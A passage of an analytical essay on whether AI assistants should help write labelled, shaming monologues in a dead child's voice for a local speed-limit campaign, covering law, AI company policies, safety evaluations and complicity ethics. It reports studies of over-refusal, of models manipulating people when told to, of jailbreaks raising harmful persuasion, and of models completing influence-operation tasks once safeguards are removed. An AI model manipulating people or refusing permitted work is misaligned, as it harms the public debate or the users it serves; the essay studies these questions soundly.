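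The survivor's version is the only one in which the apparent speaker can correct the script, and she can do so only if she reads it before the meeting. If the assistant adds an accusation and she doesn't notice, she may have to defend a sentence she would never have written.

### What the law covers

Laws on imitating the dead grew largely out of celebrities' control over the commercial use of their names and faces, so they don't fit well when the victim is a child who died on a county road. U.S. laws vary by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has treated every person's voice as property since July 2024, according to Afterlife AI's *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026), and the right lasts at least ten years after death. If the campaign cloned the girl's voice in Tennessee without asking, her estate might be able to sue, though the First Amendment could limit a claim over political speech.

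New York's law is narrower. It covers people who lived in the state when they died and whose voice or likeness had commercial value at death or gained it because of their death, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026). A child whose murder became national news might qualify, but a girl whose death made only the local paper probably wouldn't. The current version took effect on 11 December 2025 and exempts some expressive works, including criticism and commentary (Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) adds that a documentary may use a replica to show a dead celebrity as themselves without consent. A campaign could argue that its video does much the same.

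The post-mortem right of publicity lasts 40 years in New York and 70 in California. Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* describes liability in California of $10,000 or more for putting an unauthorised replica of a "deceased personality" in a film or recording. Some states considered bills in 2026 that would extend protection to as long as 100 years, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity*. A presidential executive order has made it uncertain whether federal law will override New York's rules, according to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* (2026).

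These laws cover imitated voices and faces. A volunteer who reads the assistant's monologue aloud in an ordinary voice hasn't replicated anyone. However much the words hurt the parents nobody asked in version (b), they would probably have no claim under these laws.

The labelling laws also don't cover most of the speed-limit example. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-made performers, with fines of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. But according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent* (2026), the duty falls on people who make advertisements for a commercial purpose. More than half the states have laws on deceptive AI media in elections, but these mostly protect candidates from fabricated footage shortly before a vote, so most wouldn't cover a simulated dead child asking a council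 for a lower speed limit. Courts may not uphold the strictest of these laws. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down on First Amendment grounds a California law against deceptive election deepfakes.

European Union law goes further. The AI Act requires organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, and set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The Act also requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that checked its script could therefore probably publish the words without a label. Since October 2025, separate EU rules have required political advertisements to show who paid for them.

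European law gives the dead themselves less protection. Kozlovski and colleagues explain that data protection law mostly stops applying when a person dies, though France lets people leave instructions about their data and Italy lets heirs exercise some of a dead person's rights. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that interfering with a dead relative's memory can violate the rights of the living, so the girl's parents would have to claim that they themselves were harmed. The AI Act bans some systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but nobody has yet settled whether grief counts as one.

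A campaign could go beyond what these laws require, with captions identifying who wrote the words and who paid, but that would only address deception, and disagreeing would be as socially risky as before.

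## What do AI companies' rules say, and do their models follow them?

The assistant that the volunteer asks to write the monologue is subject to its company's rules. As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have strict rules about deception, but neither clearly bans a message that is honest and labelled yet makes disagreement look cruel, though a few clauses come close. No published test appears to have checked how models respond to requests for such a message, so nobody outside the companies can predict with much confidence what the models would do.

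Customers who break a usage policy can lose their accounts. But the model may decline a request that the policy permits or carry out one that it forbids.

### Deception under Anthropic's usage policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in effect since 12 November 2026, forbids users to impersonate real people or invent personas in order to attribute words falsely or mislead audiences about where the words came from. An invented child presented as real plainly breaks that rule. An edit that gives a living survivor accusations she never made probably breaks it too, if the campaign passes them off as hers. The labelled monologue that the parents approved doesn't, because the audience knows that the girl never said the words. The rule also exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

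The parents' consent makes no difference under this rule, although it once might have. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned false attribution "without consent or legal right", and Anthropic has since removed those words. This is an improvement, because consent no longer excuses misleading an audience. But a campaign that labels its recording doesn't break the rule even if the parents haven't consented. They would have to rely on a separate ban on violating privacy rights. That ban largely follows privacy law, which often gives the dead little protection.

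A labelled composite can still break Anthropic's rules. Anthropic bans false or misleading information in political contexts, including about policies, so a composite crash can't be used to mislead the council about what a lower speed limit would prevent. Anthropic also bars users from concealing who sponsored a message meant to influence officials. That would prohibit a campaign from playing its own script as if it came from the parents alone.

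The rules on synthetic media in politics cover only undisclosed fakes that appear to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet, so they don't cover fakes that appear to come from a nine-year-old. Mass automated calls to officials break the rules only if they conceal their artificial origin. The 2024 calls to Congress in the voices of shooting victims would not break the rules, because they disclosed the use of AI.

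### Does any clause reach emotional pressure?

The word "manipulative" appears once in Anthropic's policy, in a ban on any product or service that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing decision-making. A single speech isn't a product or service, but a website that wrote every visitor a new appeal that was socially impossible to rebut would be. Whether the ban covered that website would depend on whether shaming people impairs their decisions. It may not always do so, since a councillor who keeps quiet to protect her seat may have decided rationally.

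Another of Anthropic's rules forbids users to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". It appears among bans on promoting suicide, eating disorders and harassment, so it is more likely to concern personal cruelty than harsh political criticism. Taken literally, it covers a monologue meant to make opponents look heartless, particularly if only two councillors oppose the limit and everyone knows who they are. But it would also cover a letter telling the mayor that she ought to be ashamed of her record, which Anthropic can hardly have meant to ban. A script that named one councillor and held her up to contempt would be more likely to break the rule than a line about "anyone who votes no".

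The clause that best describes the harm is in Anthropic's section on democracy, which bans content designed to "discourage legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation". Speaking against a motion is political participation, and the volunteer wants to discourage it. But the fear of looking cruel probably doesn't amount to intimidation. The word usually implies a threat, and the same clause deals with suppressing voter turnout, which suggests that Anthropic had in mind people who frighten voters away from the polls.

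On the most natural reading, then, Anthropic's rules let customers commission the labelled monologue, including its accusation. The stricter readings matter more now because the company can act on less evidence. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the new policy with the previous one. Anthropic used to reserve the right to suspend a customer if it learned of a violation, and now it needs only to suspect one. It has also added milder responses, such as a warning, which might be how a volunteer who is unsure what "shame" covers finds out.

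### How Anthropic's rules on politics changed

Two years earlier, every version of the volunteer's request would have broken Anthropic's rules. In June 2024, the company barred users from promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position" and from lobbying officials about legislation or policy. The ban covered nearly all political advocacy and did not single out appeals that block replies. It ruled out the labelled monologue, a plain third-person account of the crash with a request for a lower limit, and help with a living survivor's own speech.

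Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the company had adopted the broad ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democracy. Users had complained that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the company therefore banned only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted particular voters. It still barred lobbying materials containing demonstrably false claims, but honest campaigners could now ask Claude for help.

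In the November 2026 version, Anthropic went further and dropped its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", Rijo reports. But it tightened its rules on deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company had already prohibited this in several sections of the policy, and it combined those rules into one section that covers both political and commercial deception.

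The volunteer can now ask for seven monologues, one for each councillor, as long as they deceive nobody and don't misuse private information. Tailoring adds little to an AI's persuasiveness, so this should make little difference to what the councillors believe, but it might do more to silence them. Suppose the local paper once reported that a councillor's brother had died in a crash. A writer who knows this can work out what she would find hardest to answer. Experiments that measure changes of opinion wouldn't show whether the monologue silenced her.

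### Claude's own appeals and the user's

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard for what Claude itself tells people. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant", and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If a councillor asked Claude whether to back the limit, it could describe how the girl died, because that is true and bears on the vote, but it couldn't tell the councillor that only heartless people vote no.

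A script for the volunteer is different because the constitution's honesty rules cover Claude's sincere assertions, and a speechwriter doesn't assert everything in a client's speech. Without some such distinction, Claude couldn't write a villain's dialogue or argue the other side for a student preparing for a debate. The constitution therefore treats helping users persuade other people as a question of avoiding harm.

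How firm the answer is depends on which rule applies. Anthropic wants Claude to treat honesty as something close to an absolute rule. If that rule governed the monologue, Claude would have to leave out the false accusation, however many lives the campaign might save. To avoid harm, Claude instead has to consider how likely and serious the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it, then weigh that against the value of helping. A speed limit in one county is a fairly small matter, since the council can reverse its vote next year. The judgment would be different if the same script were used in a national campaign for a war.

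Under the constitution, Claude should also care about how societies debate and make decisions. This is a reason to hesitate before helping write a message meant to stop people from replying, though Claude has to judge how much one council meeting matters in that respect.

If the campaign makes the girl interactive, with Claude writing her answers live, it becomes harder to separate Claude's words from the user's. Anthropic tells Claude not to manipulate the users it talks to against their own interests, for instance by exploiting their emotions, even when a business customer asks it to. A councillor who typed questions to the girl's avatar would therefore have some protection that she lacks when listening to a recording in the hall.

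### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, look much stricter. Customers may not use its services to "manipulate or deceive people", to exploit people's vulnerabilities, or for political campaigning or lobbying. A volunteer trying to get a council to lower a speed limit is lobbying by almost any ordinary definition. Read literally, the ban would cover all six versions of the request, much as Anthropic's did in 2024.

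OpenAI's own explanation of its rules, a help page called *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, is more permissive. It defines political campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. That definition does not cover messages about a vote by seven councillors. The page also says campaigns and advocates may get help with speeches, scripts and talking points "that will be delivered by a person". It mentions lobbying without defining it. The most likely reading is that ChatGPT may help the volunteer write something to read aloud at the meeting, but a system for sending monologues to every official in the state would break the rules.

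OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, and its examples show that it is mainly worried about scale and automation. Still, a preference for speeches that people deliver has a side benefit at a council meeting, because a speaker, unlike a recording, can take questions.

The same help page bans fake testimonials, which rules out presenting an invented child as real. The ban may not cover a labelled speech in a dead girl's voice, because the examples OpenAI lists alongside fake testimonials, including fake comments and fake letters from voters, all involve deception. One could still argue that the speech is a fake testimonial, since she never testified to anything.

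OpenAI's rule on likenesses also depends on the risk of confusion. Customers may not use someone's image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule would therefore seem to allow a clearly labeled clone of the girl's voice, even if nobody had asked her parents.

The remaining rule is the ban on manipulating people, but OpenAI's policy doesn't define manipulation. The labelled monologue is acceptable if manipulation has to be hidden, but not if pressure also counts. Philosophers have argued for decades about which view is right, so a volunteer can't reasonably be expected to know.

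OpenAI's instructions to its models have tended to link political manipulation with targeting. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier edition had a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI committed not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". That last phrase describes fairly well the monologue's effect on a councillor who would otherwise have spoken. But the commitment concerns actions aimed at chosen targets or carried out on a large scale, and a single speech at one county's meeting is at most a marginal case. Outside such red lines, models generally had to do what users asked.

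The newest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI has therefore organised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

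The volunteer and the councillor both have agency, and writing the accusation helps the volunteer act but makes it harder for the councillor to act. Care includes attending to the circumstances of people the work affects, which is a reason to side with the councillor and the girl's family. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of the whole approach, is a reason to side with the volunteer.

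Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The labelled monologue is a difficult case because no one is lying, the cause is respectable, the parents agree, and the user has openly said the aim is to make other people look heartless.

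### Other companies, and rules about the dead

Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI barred users from impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosure in order to deceive. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, banned impersonation without consent or a legal right. The 2025 policy of xAI, which makes Grok, was shorter and mostly required users to obey the law, avoid harming people, and respect rights such as privacy and publicity. Google and Meta also banned bullying, but none of the three companies had a rule aimed at honest emotional pressure.

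The companies also differed in how much they told the public before the midterms. Tech Policy Press compared the election plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that no other major platform had yet made a public statement about generative AI in the campaign.

Companies that clone voices and faces have focused their rules on permission. ElevenLabs, which clones voices, has required users to have consent or a legal right to the voice. In 2024 it licensed the voices of several dead actors, including Judy Garland and James Dean, from their estates. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, has required consent from the person depicted, which a dead child can't give. OpenAI's video app Sora had looser rules at first. In October 2025, after users had made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI blocked depictions of him at his estate's request and said that representatives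 of other public figures who had recently died could request the same.

Rules about permission help the parents who weren't asked, but not a councillor who wants to respond to a recording the parents approved.

The main documents compare as follows:

| Document | Deception | Targeting | Emotional pressure | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | Banned in detail | No general ban; privacy rules still apply | No direct rule, though bans on shaming and intimidation might apply | Allowed if disclosed |
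| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Claude must not deceive; helping a user to do so depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Strict for Claude's own appeals; for a user's, depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |
| OpenAI's usage policies, November 2026 | Banned | Banned for campaign messages | Manipulating people is banned but not defined | Consent needed if the result could confuse people |
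| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Covered by other rules, not by the red lines | Targeted manipulation is a red line | Covered only if it counts as manipulation or undermines autonomy | No red line |
| Google's policy, December 2024 | Banned | Only limits on using personal data | Only bullying and intimidation | Disclosure needed, for the living and the dead |
| Meta's Llama 4 policy, 2025 | Banned | Only limits on using private data | Only bullying and harassment | Consent or a legal right needed |

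### The European ban on manipulative AI

Anthropic's clause on manipulative products closely resembles Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause somebody significant harm.

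The labelled monologue could well lead councillors to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, which is its purpose. The other conditions are harder to meet. A councillor who knows all about the junctions but votes for the limit out of fear is still fully informed. Residents who never hear about the junctions are less informed, but they don't vote. It is also unclear whether the AI system is using the technique when it writes a script that a person decides to play.

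The biggest obstacle to applying Article 5 is its requirement of significant harm. A lower speed limit rarely does anyone significant harm. Opponents who argued that it would delay an ambulance would have to show that the delay was likely to hurt a patient and that the limit passed because of the monologue. A poorer debate is a loss, but it is spread thinly over a whole county, and Article 5 is about harm to particular people or groups. The article is much better suited to a case like a chatbot that frightens a lonely person into handing over their savings.

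### How well do models follow the rules?

Anthropic has published the most about elections. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 600 prompts modelled on how people talk to Claude. Half were harmful, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent, which is about one mistake.

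To score such a test, someone has to decide in advance which requests are harmful. Under Anthropic's rules, the labelled monologue would presumably count as legitimate campaign content. A model that declined to write the line about heartless opponents might then lose marks.

The models did slightly worse in longer conversations. Anthropic simulated people who tried to build an influence operation step by step, using fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 per cent. Additional monitoring and instructions apply once the models are in public use, which should catch some of the inappropriate responses.

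Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models would plan and run a whole influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When the researchers removed the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, so the refusals didn't come from a lack of ability. Unlike the labelled monologue, though, the simulated operations depended on deception.

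Anthropic's figures on real use have the same limitation, because they count only conversations that broke its rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, of which about 0.002 per cent, or about five, broke its election rules. By Election Day, about 10 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse remained rare. If a labelled reply-blocking appeal breaks no rule, Claude could have written thousands of them without affecting these figures. Misuse can also be serious even when the percentage is low, because a single conversation can produce a great deal of propaganda.

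Another of the company's tests measures whether Claude treats political viewpoints alike. A model loses marks if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96. These scores are some evidence against the worry that an assistant would write a tearful monologue for one party and lecture the other about manipulation. But a model would also score well if it wrote equally tearful monologues for both.

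Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing whether new models could persuade or manipulate people before releasing them, and would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how customers used the models. OpenAI does test whether its models follow its own specification, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests for this and called the Model Spec a "north star". OpenAI had already acknowledged in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec that its models didn't yet fully reflect it.

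Outside researchers have also found gaps between rules and behaviour. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against more than 100 statements in the companies' own specifications, using AI models to write the test prompts and judge the answers. Compliance differed by up to 20 per cent between companies. The models are now old and AI judges make mistakes, so the exact figure matters less than the general finding that a published rule doesn't reliably show what a model will do. For the labelled monologue, it isn't clear which rule an auditor would check.

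A test by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, is closer to the subject because it measures whether models try to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal and colleagues had one AI model play a persuader and another its target, while a third judged whether the persuader was trying to persuade. The topics ranged from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and joining a terrorist group. Many models were often willing to argue for harmful things, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) could make them more willing.

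FAR.AI's harmful cases are harmful because of what the persuader argues for. A model could refuse every request to recruit for terrorists and still write the line calling opponents of a lower speed limit heartless, because a lower speed limit is a harmless cause.

The Google DeepMind experiments are closer in method, because Gemini used manipulative techniques in some of its replies when told to, even on ordinary subjects such as police cameras. The other replies don't show that it refused, since it may not have seen an opportunity to use those techniques, or the AI judge may have missed them. But Gemini wasn't writing a script for someone else or speaking for a dead child.

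None of these tests gives a model the volunteer's request or one much like it. A test that did would need more than two possible results. A model might write the girl's story without the accusation, include the accusation but warn the volunteer about it, or first ask whether the parents have agreed. Researchers who recorded only whether the model complied or refused would have to count all three as compliance, although only the second would certainly produce a script with the line about heartless opponents.

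## What are the arguments for helping and for refusing?

No company rule clearly settles whether an assistant should write the labelled monologue, so the answer depends on what the monologue does and who is responsible for it. The premises of each argument are numbered to make it easier to see which claim people disagree about. Unless stated otherwise, in every case the girl's parents have agreed and a label says that the words are a simulation, but the volunteer wants opponents to look heartless.

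### If a speechwriter may write it

1. Emotional advocacy is lawful and a normal part of politics.
2. Speechwriters and advertisers write it for their clients.
3. An assistant may write whatever a conscientious professional may write.
4. So an assistant may write the monologue.

U.S. law strongly supports premise 1. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to press for racial equality. At church meetings, supporters read out the names of people who broke the boycott, and a local Black newspaper printed them. The merchants won damages for seven years of lost business, but the Supreme Court threw out the award in NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982). It held that speech remains protected even if it may "embarrass others or coerce them into action", and that the merchants could recover only losses caused by unlawful conduct, such as violence.

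The ruling limits what governments may punish and doesn't oblige anyone to help write such speech. But the case is awkward for people who object to all social pressure, because the organisers used that pressure against a system that had denied them equal rights. An objector might reply that the monologue also shames people for speaking, while the organisers shamed people for shopping.

Professional codes support premise 2 mainly because most don't mention the problem. *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics*, written by a speechwriters' association, says the work will always be "ethically fraught". It tells writers to confront clients who want deceptive material and to serve listeners as well as the speaker. It has no rule about exploiting suffering, though a writer who took that duty to listeners seriously would hesitate over a line meant to keep some of them quiet.

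Members of the American Association of Political Consultants sign AAPC's *Professional Code of Ethics* every year, promising to avoid racist, sexist and religiously intolerant appeals and to document any criticism of an opponent "accurately and fully". An appeal implying that a councillor is heartless because she prefers the lights might not meet that standard of documentation. In public relations, PRSSA at WSU's *Code of Ethics*, a student chapter's copy of a national code, commits members to informed public debate and to respecting "all opinions", but the national society has stopped emphasising enforcement.

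Under Article 2 of the International Chamber of Commerce's advertising code (ICC, 2024), marketing should not "without justifiable reason, play on fear or exploit misfortune or suffering". Other articles require genuine testimonials and permission from anyone portrayed, and forbid holding any group up to public contempt. A company that used the dead girl's voice to sell car seats, and called parents who didn't buy one heartless, would break several of these rules. The rules don't apply to the campaign because the code excludes political campaigns and statements on public policy.

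Charities have written guidance on this problem. Dóchas, an Irish network of aid organisations, publishes a communications guide that also covers the copywriters its members hire. It advises them to avoid evoking pity, let people tell their own stories, and say so if they have substantially edited someone's words. It also says contributors should be able to see a draft and withdraw their consent. On AI, ACT Alliance's *Fully Ai generated images hurt the dignity of communities* recommends a "red line" against fabricating human suffering. Mensen met een Missie's *AI Images and Ethics* (2025) warns that using images of invented people may seem to free an organisation from its ethical duties, although such images can still exploit suffering. The same worry applies to a composite child, whose story is assembled from those of several real children.

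A speechwriter may well write the monologue without breaking a professional code, but a charity's copywriter probably shouldn't write it. "A conscientious professional" is therefore a less definite standard than premise 3 suggests. A human writer also works for a few clients and can refuse the next job, while an assistant gives roughly the same answer to everyone who asks what this volunteer asked.

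### Who loses when an assistant refuses?

1. A campaign with money can hire somebody else to write the script.
2. A bereaved family without money often can't.
3. Refusing therefore gives richer campaigns an advantage.
4. An assistant shouldn't do that without a strong reason.

Premise 1 looks sound. AAPC (2025) reported that 86 per cent of political consultants had used AI and a third used it daily. A campaign with a consultant can have an assistant write most of the script and the consultant add the accusation.

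Assistants sometimes refuse without good reason. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families on requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75 per cent of the time, even when the request contained nothing dangerous and the model had discussed what was wrong with the rule. The volunteer isn't trying to break a rule, so the figure doesn't apply directly. Still, a model might just as readily reject a request that mentions a dead child and heartless opponents, regardless of what the campaign needs.

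The best objection is to premise 3, because the advantage depends on what the assistant withholds. If it refuses everything, a mother who has never spoken in public loses help with a speech that matters enormously to her, whereas she loses only one sentence if it just leaves out the accusation. She could write that sentence herself, and it probably wouldn't persuade the councillors anyway.

Defenders of helping can answer that grieving people are often angry, and that an assistant should not try to make them sound reasonable. This reply is strong when the mother speaks for herself. If she wants to tell the council that it let her daughter die, an assistant should help her say so, and a councillor can answer her. The reply is weaker when a volunteer expresses that anger in the daughter's voice.

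### Judging whose grief is fair

1. An assistant that refuses only unfair appeals has to judge which ones are unfair.
2. People's judgements about this tend to follow their politics, and assistants learn from what people write.
3. So the assistant's refusals will favour some causes over others.
4. An assistant that serves the whole public shouldn't favour causes in this way.

Critics can reject premise 1 if the assistant judges the wording instead of the grief. A sentence claiming that everyone who votes no has a bad motive is easy to recognise, whatever the vote is about.

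But even a rule about wording can affect causes unequally. The campaign for a lower speed limit can cite a girl's death, while the present limit mostly benefits thousands of drivers who each save a few minutes. A rule against shaming people in a victim's voice therefore mainly restricts the campaign. Without the rule, the drivers are at a disadvantage, because saving a few minutes has far less emotional appeal. Since neither policy is neutral in its effects, the risk of bias is a better reason to test assistants carefully than to have them write every accusation.

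### Answering speech with speech

1. Anyone who dislikes the monologue is free to answer it.
2. Letting people answer unfair speech is better than refusing to help write it.
3. So an assistant should help the volunteer, and help opponents too.

Opponents are legally free to answer, but the accusation is meant to make answering unpleasant. The best defence of premise 1 is that the reply needn't come from the councillor at that moment. A bereaved father might reply, or a newspaper might print a reply the next day. The councillor could also ask the same assistant for help, and it might suggest: "I'm so sorry about what happened to her. I want to prevent the next death, and I think lighting the junctions would do more."

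This is a decent reply, and she might not have thought of it under pressure. But the assistant can only suggest the words, and she still has to say them in front of the parents. If the vote comes right after the recording, a letter in the next day's paper is too late. More speech is a better remedy in a long campaign, such as the one over the guns used in school shootings, where opponents have months to reply.

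Premise 2 has some support from John Stuart Mill, who in *On Liberty* wanted public opinion, not the law, to condemn unfair attacks case by case. An assistant's refusal to write the accusation doesn't have the force of law, but it carries more weight than one citizen's opinion when the company's assistant serves much of the public.

### The argument for refusing

1. The volunteer wants to make disagreement costly, not to give reasons.
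2. This harms listeners and the debate.
3. An assistant that writes the monologue contributes materially to the harm.
4. One assistant serves every side, so helping at scale could make the tactic routine.
5. So the assistant should refuse.

Defenders of helping can point out that the volunteer surely wants both, because the monologue describes a real crash as well as shaming opponents. They can also say that a good argument makes disagreement uncomfortable too, since nobody likes to look foolish. But a councillor embarrassed by a good argument can recover by making a better one. The accusation embarrasses her whether she is right or wrong, and a better argument about the junctions may make her look even colder. Premise 1 therefore describes the accusation accurately, but not the rest of the script.

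Both sides can cite Mill on premise 2. He thought that when popular opinion was one-sided, neglected truths needed one-sided defenders too, because forceful people were the most likely to get attention. His example was Rousseau, whose attacks on civilisation startled contemporaries who admired their own age too much. By the same reasoning, if the county has ignored its road deaths for years, a minute of unfair persuasion might do it good.

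However, Mill thought clashes between partisans mainly helped calmer bystanders who heard both sides. He feared "the quiet suppression of half" the truth more than a violent argument. He would support a shocking recording that started a fierce debate about road deaths, but not one that ended the debate about the junctions. The harm at one meeting may still be small.

### How complicit is the assistant?

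Whether the assistant shares responsibility for that harm is a question about complicity. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, and each is fully responsible. A person who merely overlooks a wrong may not contribute to it at all.

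An assistant that writes the script contributes only indirectly, because the campaign decides whether to play it. If the assistant played the girl and answered councillors live, it would be much closer to committing the wrong itself.

Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the account to fertility doctors whose clinics promote unproven treatments. They ask whether a doctor acts voluntarily and knows, or should know, about the problem and their own part in it. They then ask how much the doctor contributes and how far they share the clinic's purpose. A doctor can be complicit without sharing that purpose, but sharing it makes the complicity worse.

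The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Responsibility" covers both knowledge and voluntariness, and "badness" means how bad the main wrong is. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and badness is 0.3 because one unfair line at a county meeting is a modest wrong. The other figures are invented too:

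| What the assistant does | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the aim, writes the accusation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Told the aim, suggests a crueller accusation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Told the aim, writes only the girl's story | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Not told, but the request includes the accusation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Not told, writes only the girl's story; volunteer adds the accusation later | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

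The order of the results matters more than the figures. An assistant is more to blame for the same words if it knows the aim. Leaving out the accusation reduces the blame but doesn't remove it, because the volunteer may put the accusation back. An eager assistant is the most to blame, though the formula may exaggerate how much, because it gives a shared purpose full weight however minor the wrong is.

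Relying so heavily on what the assistant knows about a user's intent also encourages users to hide it. If the assistant refuses volunteers who say they want to make opponents look heartless, the next volunteer will leave that out. An assistant can't question everyone who wants a tribute to a dead child, but it can fairly ask about a request that contains an accusation. It should probably pay more attention to what the script says than to whether the user admitted their intent.

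*An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article on giving drug users safer drugs, describes Gregory Mellema's account of complicity, which leaves little room for the defence that somebody else would write the message. On this account, if Red sells Pat a gun for a murder, Red is complicit even though Pat could have bought one elsewhere. Lepora and Goodin give the defence somewhat more weight, because they ask whether the wrong would still have happened in similar circumstances without the contribution. The volunteer could write the accusation in a minute, so on their account the assistant contributes less than a smuggler who gets an assassin's rifle past security, but it still contributes.

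Voluntariness is harder to apply. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery without deserving blame. One could say that a trained model likewise doesn't choose its answers. The company would then be responsible instead, because it chose how to train the model and could expect requests like this one. The advertisers' code similarly applies ICC standards to AI developers as far as their work affects the advertising.

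AI researchers have also begun to use the idea of complicity. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) uses the term "complicit facilitation" for helping users break the law. The monologue is lawful, so a model could do well on a test for complicit facilitation and still write it.

Helping could be justified even if it makes the assistant complicit. Lepora and Goodin accept that an aid worker may have to supply a warlord to feed starving people, but they want the worker to admit that supplying the warlord was wrong. Similarly, the lives that a lower limit might save could justify helping this campaign, but they wouldn't make the accusation fair.

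### Would the tactic wear out?

According to premise 4 of the argument for refusing, the tactic would become routine if AI assistants widely helped with it. But if every campaign featured a weeping child, audiences might stop being moved by it.

In the earlier example of a hundred residents, all forty supporters but only ten of the sixty opponents spoke after the monologue was played. If opponents also play their recording of the man whose ambulance came too late, with the same accusation, speaking for either side carries the same penalty of 5.5. Supporters vary as opponents do in how much they value speaking their mind, so ten opponents and about seven supporters speak. The reporter gets the balance of opinion roughly right but hears about 17 people, compared with 90 before either side played anything.

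Equal access therefore corrects the false impression of support but silences more people, at least while the tactic still works. If audiences tire of it and the penalty falls to 2.5 for each side, about 67 people speak, which is a big improvement but still fewer than before.

No published study appears to have tested whether such appeals become less effective with repetition. The fear of looking cruel might well fade, since residents who have heard the same accusation in four campaigns may stop taking it seriously. A councillor's wish not to hurt the girl's parents probably wouldn't fade, because their loss is just as great however many similar recordings the councillor has heard.

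If this kind of speech loses its effect, that could also hurt the bereaved people whom the argument for helping is meant to protect. A survivor who speaks to the council in her own words might face members who have learned to distrust such speech.

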